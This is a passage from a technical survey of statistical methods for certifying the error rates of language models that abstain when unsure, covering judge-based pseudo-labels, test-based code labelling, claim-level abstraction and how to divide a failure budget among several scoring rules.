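| Term | Bound needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| False entailment | upper (the limit F) | human labels, compared with the judge's |
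| False non-entailment | lower | human labels, compared with the judge's |
| Pseudo-labelled error | upper | the judge's labels only |

The unlabelled data helps with the pseudo-labelled error, since thousands of unlabelled answers make the margin for sampling error on that term small. The two terms for the judge's mistakes still depend on the smaller human-labelled set, but a good judge rarely makes mistakes, and binomial margins are narrow for rare events. With a poor judge, the margins on the three terms could easily add up to more than the margin from counting human-labelled errors directly.

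Lee and colleagues try five values of F for each rule, dividing the allowed probability of failure among them, and keep the lowest bound. They then average that bound with the one from human labels alone, weighting roughly by the numbers of unlabelled and labelled answers. Averaging seems wasteful, because both bounds apply to the same error rate and hold simultaneously with the required probability. The smaller one is therefore valid by itself, and the average can't be below it.

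The proof also treats the entailment threshold as fixed when it bounds false non-entailment, even though the same human labels determined the threshold. This gap probably has little effect, and a developer could close it by reserving some of the human labels for that bound.

### What the pseudo-labels achieved in 2024

The experiments used Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. Both language models tested are now far behind current ones. The experiments set aside four fifths of the human-labelled answers for calibration. SGen-Sup used all of these calibration answers, about 3,700 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. SGen-Semi used 75% of them, plus 10,000 unlabelled answers.

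Lee and colleagues report coverage of 73.34% for SGen-Semi and 75.35% for SGen-Sup with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 31.73% and 29.59% with Alpaca-7B. They conclude that pseudo-labelling roughly matches full supervision with a quarter fewer human labels.

The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because the SGen-Sup figures are averages over two scoring models, while SGen-Semi could choose between them or combine them. The table gives the coverage for each score separately. (Two SGen-Sup entries, 64.7% and 41.5%, follow from the reported average and the other score's result.)

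| Method and score | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SGen-Sup, token probability | 64.7% | 17.7% |
| SGen-Sup, self-consistency | 86.0% | 41.5% |
| SGen-Semi, token probability | target not met | target not met |
| SGen-Semi, self-consistency | 77.7% | 32.0% |
| SGen-Semi, choosing among scores | 73.3% | 31.7% |

When both methods used the same score, full supervision did better every time. A developer who knew to use self-consistency would have lost about eight percentage points of coverage on GPT-3.5-Turbo by replacing about 900 human labels with pseudo-labels. The pattern was similar on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, at a 15% target. SGen-Semi answered 85.0% of questions, while SGen-Sup answered 89.6% with its better score and 31.9% with its worse one.

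These results don't show how much the unlabelled data contributed. Measuring that would require running SGen-Sup with the same 75% of labels. Lee and colleagues did find that coverage increased as they added unlabelled answers. The bound also appears loose, since SGen-Semi's test error was 15.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 6.9% for Alpaca-7B, against a target of 25%.

They also tried pseudo-labels with no correction for the judge's mistakes. For GPT-3.5-Turbo with self-consistency, the uncorrected method answered 79.1% of questions with an 18.4% error rate, so it met the target with higher coverage than the corrected method. The judge's mistakes were evidently harmless here, but a developer couldn't have known that without human labels.

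### When an automatic judge supplies the labels

If a judge supplies every label and the developer ignores its mistakes, the bound still holds for the rate of answers that the judge labels wrong. It can fail for the true error rate if the judge is lenient and accepts wrong answers. Exact match is an extreme case of a strict judge. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, so false entailment is close to zero and the bound holds for the true error rate too, but coverage is much lower.

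When the judge misses wrong answers, more calibration data can make false certificates more likely. Suppose the true selective error rate is 12% and the judge misses a quarter of the wrong answers while never rejecting a right one. The judged error rate is then 9%. With a 10% target, δ = 0.05 and 200 returned answers, the rule passes in about 8% of calibration sets. With 20,000 returned answers it passes almost every time, and every certificate is false because the true error rate exceeds the target. The failure budget δ covers sampling error but not bias in the judge.

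The identity shows how to correct for a judge of known quality. Take the example of 200 returned answers again, and let the judge mark 10 of them wrong. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the judged error rate is 8.3%. Now suppose that at most 3% of all returned answers are wrong but labelled right. The developer may know nothing about how often the judge rejects right answers, but that term can only lower the error rate, so leaving it out is safe:

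Û = 3% + 8.3% = 11.3%

The rule met the 10% target before the correction but fails it afterward. To pass now, its bound on the judged error rate must be 7% or less, which allows at most 7 of 200 answers to be marked wrong. Without label error, the limit would be 12.

To establish the 3% limit with 95% confidence, human checkers need to examine 99 returned answers, even if they find no false entailments. This limit and the bound on the judged error rate can each fail with probability up to 5%, so the total failure probability would be up to 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer could allow each bound a 2.5% failure probability. The human check then needs 122 answers, the bound on the judged error rate rises to 9.0%, and Û becomes 12.0%.

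The checked answers should be ones that the selection rule returns, because a judge may make more mistakes on confident answers than on others. For example, a popular misconception could easily get a high confidence score and also be marked correct by the judge.

The correction is much smaller if the judge accepts 3% of the *wrong* answers than if it makes false entailments on 3% of all *returned* answers. In the first case, the judge catches at least 97% of the errors, so the true error rate is at most 8.3% / 0.97, or 8.6%, and the rule passes.

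### Code: correctness by running tests

Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, label generated programs by running them on tests, without human annotators. People find it hard to tell by reading whether two programs do the same thing. Each problem in their datasets comes with a reference program, which they run under a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random inputs and then alters them to reach new parts of the code. Each input, paired with the reference program's output, becomes a test, and they collected at least 600 tests per problem.

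A generated program counts as correct if it would pass at least a set share (65% by default) of the tests the fuzzer can produce. Since the true pass rate is unknown, the procedure runs tests until a lower confidence bound on it reaches 65%, with a 5% chance of error, and then labels the program correct. If the bound hasn't reached 65% after 150 tests, the procedure labels the program wrong. With the standard binomial bound, seven passes in a row are enough for a program to be labeled correct.

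A program that is really below 65% should thus be labeled "right" at most 5% of the time. Jeong and colleagues add these five percentage points to the binomial bound on the judged error rate, so a 30% target leaves 25% for judged errors. But the 5% is a share of wrong programs, so they could have used the division above instead, and a judged error bound of 28.5% would have met the target.

On the other hand, the 5% may be too low. The proof treats the number of tests as fixed in advance, but the procedure stops as soon as the results look good. A program with a pass rate just under 65% has a 4.9% chance of passing its first seven tests and getting the label. If it fails one of those seven, it can still get the label by passing 11 of 12, which raises the total chance to 7.0%, and it has further chances up to test 150. Scanning thresholds until one passes creates the same problem. Using the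 first run only to choose the number of tests, then labeling the program on a fresh batch, would fix it.

Jeong and colleagues tested GPT-4o on APPS, a set of Python programming problems, with a 30% target and δ = 0.1. They dropped about 1,600 of the 10,000 problems because the reference solution was missing or faulty or the fuzzer couldn't handle it, so the results apply only to problems like those that remained. The table gives averages over 50 random splits.

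| Method | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 43.1% |
| Exact match with the reference program | 0% | not meaningful |
| Tests, label error ignored | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Tests, label error added | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| Same, with only 21 tests per problem | 33.9% | 22.6% |

Allowing for label error reduced coverage by more than 12 percentage points. The version that ignored it had an average error rate below the target, but Jeong and colleagues report that it did not reliably stay below 30% across their runs. Using 21 tests worked as well here as using many more, presumably because seven straight passes are already enough to decide most cases, although they present the large number of tests as an advantage of fuzzing.

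The method also worked in other programming languages. With GPT-4.1 and the same target, it answered about half of the problems in C++, Java and JavaScript but only 19% in Perl, where the model made more mistakes. For CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, no threshold met the target.

The main weakness of these certificates is the definition of "right". Most users would not call a program correct if it failed a third of its tests. In one of the printed examples, a program for finding the winner of a table-tennis queue mishandles some corner cases but still qualifies with a 30% allowance for failed tests. In a separate measurement, GPT-4o's programs passed every test on 48.3% of problems and at least 70% of tests on 57.7%, so about one in six programs that qualify under that allowance had a known bug. A stricter definition requires many more tests. Showing that a program fails at most 1% of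 tests requires 299 passes in a row. Since the evaluation draws its tests from the same fuzzer, it also can't reveal bugs that the fuzzer never triggers.

### Long answers: judging and blurring single claims

A biography may contain forty separate claims, and few generated biographies are correct on all of them. A system that judges the text as a whole would have to abstain almost every time. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) instead judge each claim separately and replace doubtful ones with vaguer ones where possible, which they call selective abstraction.

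The language model writes its answer and splits it into short claims, each stating one fact about one thing. It then rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. If a claim's confidence is below the threshold, the model writes a series of weaker versions, each implied by the one before. For example, it might weaken a birth date to a month and year, then a year, then a decade. The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence reaches the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then combines the remaining claims into a readable text.

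One example is a biography of the film director George Cukor written by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The original gave his birth date as August 4, 1899 (he was born in July), and 70% of its claims had no support. At a threshold of 75, the text gave only the 1890s for his birth. The error rate fell to 38%, and the text kept 68% of the original information. At a threshold of 98, the error rate was 17%, but the text kept only 18% of the information. Some of what remained was nearly uninformative, such as "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

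Coverage here means the share of information retained, which requires a measure of information. Goren and colleagues count how many entities in Wikidata, a public database, fit a claim:

information = 1 − log(number that fit) / log(number of that type)

Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people. Of these, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" carries 0.39 units of information. "Born in England" applies to 135,340 people and carries 0.28 units. Replacing the city with the country therefore keeps about 70% of the claim's information, whereas deleting the claim loses all of it.

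The experiments covered five models, 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. Making doubtful claims less specific, rather than deleting them, reduced the error rate averaged over coverage levels by a relative 21% on the biographies and 13% on the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on the biographies. In a separate evaluation, human and language-model judges generally preferred the edited answers to the originals, although the strength of the preference depended on the model.

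All of these error rates come from an automatic fact-checker, a language model that searches Wikipedia for evidence and marks a claim unsupported if it finds none. On 500 hand-labelled claims, its precision was 0.922 and its recall 0.905. If these figures refer to the label "supported", 7.8% of the claims it accepts are wrong, and it rejects 9.5% of correct claims.

Suppose the checker marks 40% of claims unsupported. False entailment is then 7.8% of the remaining 60%, or 4.7% of all claims, and false non-entailment is 5.8% of all claims. By the identity, the true error rate is 4.7% − 5.8% + 40% = 38.9%, so the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. That is reassuring for comparing methods, but a certificate could not rely on the cancellation without a lower bound on false non-entailment. The checker's precision may also be different for edited answers, which contain far fewer wrong claims.

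Goren and colleagues also propose a way to choose the threshold. For each claim in a calibration set, they find the lowest threshold at which the surviving version is correct, then take a quantile of these values. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most α plus a small margin. Over 100 runs per model and dataset, each calibrated on 30% of the prompts, the average error rate was close to the target, with some variation between runs.

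Those calibration sets held only about 55 biographies or 23 questions, though each biography or question supplied many claims. Claims from the same biography are likely to be right or wrong together, because a model that confuses two people will get many facts wrong. A thousand claims from 55 biographies are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent claims, and a binomial bound that treated them as independent would be too low.

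## Dividing the failure budget among several scoring models

A developer usually has several candidate scoring models, and nobody knows beforehand which will separate right answers from wrong ones on a new task. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared six scores on eight datasets using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). Self-consistency had the highest AUROC on seven datasets. On TriviaQA it reached 0.82, against about 0.6 for two scores based on token probabilities. On the eighth dataset, where the models extracted data into a structured format, one of the token-probability scores reached 0.82 and self-consistency reached 0.73.

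The ranking of scores can reverse between datasets even for a single language model. With SGen-Semi and GPT-3.5-Turbo, self-consistency was the better score on Natural Questions. On SQuAD, however, Lee and colleagues' certified rule answered 86.1% of questions when it used token probability and only 21.6% when it used self-consistency. A developer who chose self-consistency based on Natural Questions would have lost three quarters of the coverage that token probability achieved on SQuAD.

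Calibrating a rule for each score and keeping the best one that passes increases the risk of error, because every additional certificate is another chance of a false one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that if m certificates were independent and each had a false-pass probability of δ, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ. For δ = 0.05, that is 14% with three rules and 69% with 23. Rules that share a calibration set are not independent, so the true figure may be lower, but the developer has no guarantee that it is below 5%.

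### Why dividing the budget works

The union bound, which earlier handled many thresholds on one score, also handles many scores. Let the developer give scoring model j a share δⱼ of the failure budget, with the shares adding up to δ. Let Fⱼ be the event that the procedure for model j issues a false certificate. Then

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₘ) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₘ = δ

The first inequality holds because a calibration set that produces two false certificates counts once on the left and twice on the right. The second holds because each procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most its share of δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the certificates is false, and the developer can deploy any rule that passed.

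The developer can reuse the calibration answers to choose among the passing rules. The main theorem in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows that once a procedure controls the chance of any false certificate, the developer can pick the certified setting that looks best on some other measure, estimated from the same data. But the developer must fix the list of scores and their shares of the failure budget before looking at the labels.

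The proof doesn't assume independence, which matters because all the rules share a calibration set. But it wastes some of the failure budget when scores agree. If two scores return nearly the same answers, an unusually lucky calibration set will make both error rates look too low, and the union bound counts that set twice.

### How SGen divides δ

Lee and colleagues run their semi-supervised method once with token probability, once with self-consistency, and once with both scores together. They give each run one third of δ.

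Each run then divides its third of the failure budget among the steps of its threshold search. For a single score, the binary search takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, where n is the total number of labelled and unlabelled calibration answers. The GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment had about 2,760 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled answers, so the search takes 14 steps. The run with both scores does a binary search over self-consistency thresholds for each token-probability threshold in an outer binary search, so it divides its third by 14², or 196.

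Each step needs several bounds. One comes from human labels alone. The others concern the judge's mistakes and the pseudo-labels, and the procedure computes three of those for each of the five limits F on false entailment. With δ = 0.02, the printed algorithms allow these failure probabilities (leaving aside 0.00001 that Lee and colleagues reserve for estimating the proportions of labelled and unlabelled answers):

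| Level | One score | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole procedure | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| One run | 1 in 150 | 1 in 150 |
| One threshold step | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 29,400 |
| Bound from human labels | 1 in 8,400 | 1 in 117,600 |
| Each bound involving the judge | 1 in 84,000 | 1 in 1,176,000 |

Dividing the failure budget this finely loosens the error bound only modestly. Suppose a rule returns 2,000 human-labelled answers and 320 are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its error rate is about 18% with the whole budget of 1 in 50, about 19% with a share of 1 in 8,400, and just under 20% with a share of 1 in 117,600.

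The bottom two rows don't add up to the row above them because the printed algorithms halve some shares once more than the proof requires. As a result, one human-label bound and fifteen judge bounds together use only five eighths of a step's share. This is harmless, and a developer could recover the other three eighths.

The division by steps is more doubtful. Its proof has the same gap as the one for Geifman and El-Yaniv's search, because the labels determine which rules the search visits. A well-ordered score closes the gap when there is only one score, but with two scores the ordering would at least have to hold along both thresholds. A safer alternative is to use a fixed grid of threshold pairs and give each pair a share of the budget. Even a grid with as many pairs as the search could possibly reach, about 163 million, would require fewer accepted answers than its size suggests. At α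 = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, with a third of the budget for the run, a rule in that grid would pass with 219 accepted answers, all correct, compared with 89 under the 196-way division.

### What the division costs

With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a single rule needs 29 accepted answers if all of them are correct. The requirement grows slowly as more rules share the budget equally:

| Rules | Share of δ per rule | Answers needed at α = 0.10 | Answers needed at α = 0.05 |
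|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 29 | 59 |
| 3 | 1.67% | 39 | 80 |
| 23 | 0.22% | 59 | 120 |

The number of correct answers needed grows logarithmically with the number of rules, because each additional correct answer multiplies the chance that a rule with a 10% error rate looks perfect by 0.9. Cutting that chance to a third, as an equal split among three rules requires, takes ln 3 / −ln 0.9, or about 10.4, further answers, whatever the chance was to begin with. Doubling the number of rules adds between six and seven answers, and multiplying it by ten adds about 22. Going from three rules to 23 adds about 19 answers, compared with about 30 for going from one to 23, and a twenty-fourth rule adds less than one.

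With plenty of labels, dividing the failure budget raises the error bound only slightly. For the earlier rule with 160 wrong answers among 2,000, the bound rises from about 9% with the full budget to 9.4% with a third of it and 9.9% with a twenty-third, so the rule still meets a 10% target.

When there are few labels, dividing the budget can determine whether the developer can certify any system. Suppose the rule returns 35 answers, all correct. With the whole budget, the upper bound on the error rate is 8.2%, and the rule passes. With a third of the budget, the bound rises to 11.0%, and the developer has no certified system. Small calibration sets are common where experts have to write the labels.

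### The GPT-3.5-Turbo comparison

Lee and colleagues ran SGen-Semi using each score alone with the whole failure budget, and using all three scores with the budget divided among them. The table shows the share of questions answered in each case.

| Model, dataset and error target | Token probability alone | Self-consistency alone | Three-way procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Natural Questions, 25% | 28.3% (not certified) | 77.7% | 73.3% |
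| Alpaca-7B, Natural Questions, 25% | 15.8% (not certified) | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, SQuAD, 15% | 86.1% | 21.6% | 85.0% |

In the first row, token probability alone missed the target because its certified bound stayed above 25%, even though the resulting rule's test error was only 6.1%. The fully supervised method had certified the same score, but a developer who had committed to it for SGen-Semi would have had no certificate. With self-consistency, the model would have answered 77.69% of questions. The three-way procedure answered 73.34% and did not require the developer to choose one score in advance.

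The gap of 4.35 percentage points is the loss from not knowing which score is better. In the other two rows the loss was about 0.3 and 1.1 points. Choosing the wrong score led to a much larger loss each time, so on these results the three-way procedure looks like a good safeguard against that mistake.

Cutting the budget to a third seems to account for little of the 4.35 points, though. At 77.7% coverage, self-consistency returns about 2,100 human-labelled calibration answers, and with a sample that size, the smaller budget raises a binomial bound by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. SGen-Semi combines several such bounds, so the total effect may be a little larger. Going from 73.3% to 77.7% coverage raised the test error by about two points, so raising the bound by a quarter of a point should reduce coverage by well under one point.

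The rest of the gap probably depends on which rule the procedure selected. If it had selected self-consistency alone, coverage should have been close to 77%. It more likely selected the rule that uses both scores, for which the failure budget is divided 196 ways and which withholds every answer that fails on either score. SGen-Semi keeps the passing rule with the highest error bound, which may not be the one with the highest coverage. A better way of choosing among passing rules might therefore recover some of the gap without weakening the statistical guarantee.

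### Unequal shares and fixed orders

This invented example compares other ways of allocating the budget. A developer has 100 labelled answers, a target error rate of α = 0.10 and a budget of δ = 0.05. The thresholds are already fixed. The last column gives the chance that a rule with a true error rate of 10% would do at least this well. A rule passes if its share of the budget is at least as large as this number.

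| Rule | Returned | Wrong | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 45 | 4 | 53% |
| Self-consistency | 50 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Both scores | 36 | 0 | 2.3% |

With equal thirds, each rule gets 1.67% and none of them passes, although two would have passed on their own.

A developer with a reasonable guess about which score is best can give it a larger share of the failure budget. If self-consistency gets 4% and the other two scores get 0.5% each, self-consistency passes. When there are no errors, the favoured score then needs 31 answers rather than 39, and the others need 51 each. If the developer had favoured token probability, no score would have passed. The guess may come from experience with similar tasks or from a pilot sample, but not from the calibration labels themselves.

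When a rule passes its test, its share of the failure budget can also go to another rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a general scheme for this, sequential graphical testing, in which the developer decides in advance where each share goes after a success. If the self-consistency rule's share goes to the rule that uses both scores, that rule has a budget of 4.5% and passes too. The developer can then choose between two certified rules.

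The same 4% can be used twice while keeping the probability of any false certificate at most δ. A rule is bad if its true error rate exceeds the target, and good otherwise. Before the first false certificate, only good rules have passed, so only good rules have handed on their share of the budget. The most that each bad rule could have received by then is fixed by the plan, not the data, and these maximums add up to at most δ over all the bad rules. The first false certificate requires some bad rule to pass with no more than its maximum, and by the union bound this has a probability of at most δ.

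Fixed-order testing is the most unequal division, since the first rule gets the entire failure budget. Suppose the developer tests the rule that uses both scores first, then self-consistency, then token probability. The first two pass at the full 5% and the third fails. The developer can deploy self-consistency and answer half of the questions, the same coverage as with the well-chosen unequal shares. If token probability had come first, the procedure would have stopped there and left the developer with no rule to deploy.

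Thresholds on one score have a natural order, from strict to loose, but different scores do not. The multi-start version from Angelopoulos and colleagues suits this case well. Each score gets a third of δ and its own sequence of thresholds, which are tested in order, each with that full third, until one fails. The third does not have to be divided among the steps, so at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 certifying a threshold takes 39 answers if none is wrong. Dividing each third by SGen's 14 steps would raise that number to 64. *I-CALM* (2026) uses both kinds of correction for thresholds on a model's self-reported confidence, with the plain union bound as the conservative baseline.

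### Merging the scores into one

Another way to avoid dividing δ is to combine the scores into a single number. Using labelled answers not used for calibration, the developer fits a formula that predicts correctness from all the scores, then treats it as one scoring model with the full budget. Kotte proves that this preserves the guarantee, because the fixed formula is a function of the question and the answer, like any other scoring model, and the calibration answers remain independent draws.

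In the invented example, a merged score that returned 50 answers with one wrong would pass at 5%, as self-consistency alone would have. Merging is worth the additional labels only if the merged score ranks answers better than the best of the scores it combines.

Kotte found little benefit from merging scores. Merging raised AUROC in 23 of 34 combinations of model and dataset, and the average change across all 34 was a gain of 0.004. In one combination with few examples, merging lowered AUROC by 0.154 because the fitted weights did not carry over to new data. No merged score gave a certificate where every individual score had failed.

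That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Kotte's fixed-order testing starts at the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 answers. With exactly 20 accepted answers, none of the study's three error bounds can meet a 20% target, even if all 20 are correct. Merged scores tend to have spread-out values, so they could fail at the first threshold however good they were. Self-consistency takes fewer distinct values, so its strictest threshold may accept many more answers. But the small AUROC gains don't depend on the starting threshold, and they suggest that these particular scores had little to add to one another.

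Merging should help more when the scores detect different kinds of failure.

### Choosing on one sample and certifying on another

The developer can also use one set of labels to make every choice (the score, the thresholds, any merging formula) and a second set to test the resulting rule. This test gets all of δ because it is the only one run on the second set. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) describes the same trade-off for methods that return a set of possible answers. Choosing a score on separate data keeps the guarantee exact in finite samples but leaves less data for calibration.

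Whether choosing a rule on a separate tuning sample beats a union bound depends on how many labels the tuning takes. With three rules, the union bound raises the error-free requirement from 29 to 39 answers, so tuning saves labels only if it takes less than about a quarter of them. With 23 rules, it can take half. If the developer wants to choose among three scores with 20 thresholds each, the union bound over 60 rules requires 68 answers, and tuning could take up to 57% of the labels without needing more than the union bound.

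In the invented example, splitting the 100 labels in half would leave self-consistency with about 25 returned answers, and no rule can pass with fewer than 29. With 200 labels, the second half would be enough, but the equal division would work too. Self-consistency would return about 100 answers with two wrong, which passes with a share as small as 0.2%. A tuning sample therefore doesn't seem worth its labels for a handful of fixed rules, though it becomes attractive when there are many thresholds or formulas to try.

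*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) combines the two approaches. It uses the first sample to discard settings that are worse than some other setting on every measure and to order the rest, then runs fixed-order testing on the second sample. The developer can certify several settings without dividing δ among them, as long as those early in the order pass.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, applied tuning followed by certification to two scores, one for detecting wrong answers to sensible questions and one for detecting questions that have no determinate answer. Wagner tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, each on about 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware collection. A confidence score based on token probabilities could tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.64 to 0.84), but it barely distinguished answerable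 questions from unanswerable ones (0.54 to 0.67). A simple classifier that read the model's internal state just before it answered separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly (at least 0.97).

Part of this second result comes from the dataset. A classifier that used only the words in each question reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions in SelfAware differ from the answerable ones in subject and vocabulary.

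The rule with two thresholds returns an answer only if both scores are high enough. Wagner trained the scores and chose the thresholds on the tuning sample, froze them, and tested on the certification sample whether the system met two limits. The limits allow it to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to return at most 50% of the wrong answers that the model gives to answerable ones. Each limit got half of the failure budget of δ = 0.10. The table gives the share of the model's correct answers that each rule returned on a third, held-out sample.

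| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 31%, certified | 41%, not certified |
| Answerability threshold only | 44%, certified | 35%, certified |
| Merged score | 81%, certified | 47%, not certified |
| Two thresholds | 75%, certified | 47%, certified |

At 8B, using both signals more than doubled the certified share compared with using confidence alone. According to Wagner's summary, only the two-threshold rule certifies at 14B, but the detailed results show that the answerability threshold also certifies, at 35%.

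The comparison between merging and two thresholds is much less clear. The held-out sample contained only 16 correct answers from the 8B model, so 81% and 75% are 13 and 12 answers. Merging also keeps the separate certificate for each kind of error, although Wagner gives its loss as one reason to prefer two thresholds. The two limits apply to any rule, and Wagner's own results bound both rates for the merged score. With a merged score, however, the system can't tell the user whether it abstained because the question looked unanswerable or because the answer looked doubtful.

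These limits also allow many errors. Neither is a selective error rate, since each is computed over a different group of questions. Given 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, the 8B model would answer 42 of the answerable ones correctly, and the two-threshold rule would return about 31 of those answers. Under the certified limits, the rule could also return 29 wrong answers and reply to 15 unanswerable questions, so more than half of the returned answers could be wrong. The measured rates on the certification sample were much lower, with the rule returning 3 of 18 wrong answers and replying to none of 41 unanswerable questions.

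With counts this small, dividing δ equally between the two limits decided at least one result. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the two-threshold rule returned 7 of 22 wrong answers. If the true rate were 50%, a count that low would have a probability of 6.7%, which is above the 5% assigned to that limit, so the rule failed. It easily met the other limit because it replied to none of 41 unanswerable questions, which would have a probability of only 0.13% if the true rate were 15%. Had Wagner assigned 8% to the first limit and 2% to the second beforehand, the rule would have passed both. The tuning sample can legitimately be used to find out whether one limit will be much easier to meet than the other.

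Wagner also repeated the procedure 100 times with new random splits for four of the five models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two-threshold rule passed in 68 of the splits and returned 59% of correct answers on average, so the 75% in the table came from a fairly lucky split. With the other three models, it passed in 18 to 32 splits. On the held-out sample, the rules that passed never exceeded the limit on unanswerable questions and rarely exceeded the limit on wrong answers, at worst in 1 of 18 cases. The repetitions reuse the same few hundred questions, so they are weaker evidence than 100 fresh samples would be, but they give no reason to doubt the procedure.

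Questions from real users were harder. On CREPE, a set of internet forum questions, some of which rest on a false assumption, the internal classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. With a limit of 15% on the share of false-assumption questions answered, a threshold on the classifier's score passed for four of the five models. But those four systems let through only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the held-out sample.

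In the SelfAware experiments, Wagner tested four rules per model on the certification sample, each with its own failure budget of 10%, and describes each certificate as a statement about one rule at one pair of limits. A developer who ran all four rules and kept the best would have a false-certificate probability of up to 40%. Keeping the total at 10% with a union bound over the four rules would leave 1.25% for each limit. At that level, all four 8B certificates would still hold, but both 14B certificates would fail.

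## Choosing among rules that meet the bound

When several selection rules have certified error bounds at or below α, the developer may deploy any of them and can use the same calibration data to choose. The choice can greatly affect how often users get an answer, since one passing rule may answer 80% of questions and another 5%.

The simplest choice is the rule with the highest coverage. A developer might instead take the rule that is cheapest to run while answering enough questions, or assign values to answers and abstentions and take the rule with the highest certified utility. SGen takes the rule whose error bound Û is closest to the target.

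Coverage is easy to measure because counting how often a rule answers requires no labels. With 10,000 unlabelled questions, the standard error of the estimate is at most half a percentage point.

### The largest error bound as a stand-in for coverage

Lee and colleagues say they want the selective generator that abstains least among those that meet the guarantee, but SGen-Semi selects the one with the largest bound Û. For a single well-ordered score, the two criteria usually lead to the same choice, because loosening the threshold lets in more answers and more errors, so the loosest passing threshold also has the largest Û. When the candidate rules use different scores, they can lead to very different choices.

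Take a target of α = 0.25, a failure probability of 0.01 for each rule, and 500 calibration answers. Two scores lead to these rules:

| Score | Returned | Wrong | Coverage | Û |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 400 | 60 | 80% | 19.6% |
| Token probability | 25 | 1 | 5% | 23.7% |

Both rules pass, but the one with the larger bound answers one sixteenth as many questions. Each could easily be the loosest rule that passes for its score. A self-consistency score based on a few repeated answers takes only a few values, so lowering the threshold to the next value might add the other 100 answers, 75 of them wrong, and raise the error rate to 27%. For token probability, one more wrong answer would raise the bound to 28.6%.

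The margin for sampling error is under 5 percentage points for the first rule and almost 20 for the second, so the criterion favors the second rule because it has little evidence behind it. More labels would shrink the margins and bring Û closer to the true error rate, but the criterion could still choose a worse rule. For example, it would choose a rule that answers 50% of questions with a 24% error rate over one that answers 80% with a 20% error rate.

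SGen gives its two-score search smaller shares of the failure budget, so the same counts also produce a larger Û in that search. A two-score rule therefore ranks above a one-score rule under the criterion when both return the same number of answers and errors. This could help explain why the three-way procedure answered fewer questions than self-consistency alone in the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment.

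None of the published comparisons shows a loss as large as the one in the table. On SQuAD, for example, SGen-Semi answered almost as many questions as it did with the better score alone. But each search has brought its own bound close to 25%, so the remaining differences between the bounds are small and have little to do with coverage. With about 2,100 labelled answers returned, one more error moves Û by only about 0.05 percentage points. It seems unwise to choose between rules based on differences that small when their coverage may differ by 60 points.

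A binary search may end on a threshold that failed, so the code has to store the loosest threshold that passed. SGen's theorem limits the selective error rate to the Û returned with the rule, even when that Û is above α. A developer must therefore discard every rule with Û above α before choosing the one with the largest Û, or a failed rule would be selected. SGen seems to do this, because the three-way procedure for GPT-3.5-Turbo did not end up with the low coverage of the token-probability rule, whose bound missed the target.

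Replacing this criterion with a direct count of coverage would be a small change and would leave the guarantee as it is.

### Coverage against cost: 23 rules for mathematics answers

Some rules cost far more to run than others, particularly those that ask a model to solve the problem again. For their method, PriceCheck, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SGen, compared choosing the rule with the highest coverage with choosing the one with the lowest cost. They used answers from five fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to 500 competition mathematics problems. After they removed attempts without a readable answer and a few with incomplete data, 2,326 answers remained, of which 99 (4.3%) were wrong.

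To decide whether to return an answer, PriceCheck runs checks that need no reference answer. One check solves the problem again and compares the two answers. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the new solution agreed with 80% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones, and it used about 5,400 tokens. Another check, the backward probe, has one model write reasoning that leads to the proposed answer and a second model recover an answer from that reasoning. It agreed with 70% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, and it used about 1,000 tokens.

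The researchers declared 23 rules built from these checks. A unanimous rule returns an answer only if the first few fresh solutions all agree with it. A race keeps drawing fresh solutions and returns the answer if it reaches, say, two agreements before three disagreements. Otherwise it abstains. A cascade starts with a check that takes little compute and uses one that takes more only if the first is inconclusive.

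The exact binomial test is applied to each rule with an equal share of the failure budget, so a rule passes if its Clopper–Pearson bound at level δ/23 is at most α. With δ = 0.05 and the study's main target of 1.5%, a rule with no errors needs at least 406 returned answers to pass.

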